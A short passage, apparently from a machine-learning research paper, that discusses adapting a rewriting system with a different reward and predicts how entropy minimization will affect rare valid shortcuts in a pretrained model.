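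The rewriting system of Abdulsalam and colleagues would need even less adaptation, mainly a different reward. Their experiments ran on a single machine with four graphics processors. Since shortcuts are rare in the pretrained model, we expect entropy minimization to make them even rarer. If valid shortcuts became more common instead, that would be strong evidence that entropy minimization can add a new capability.
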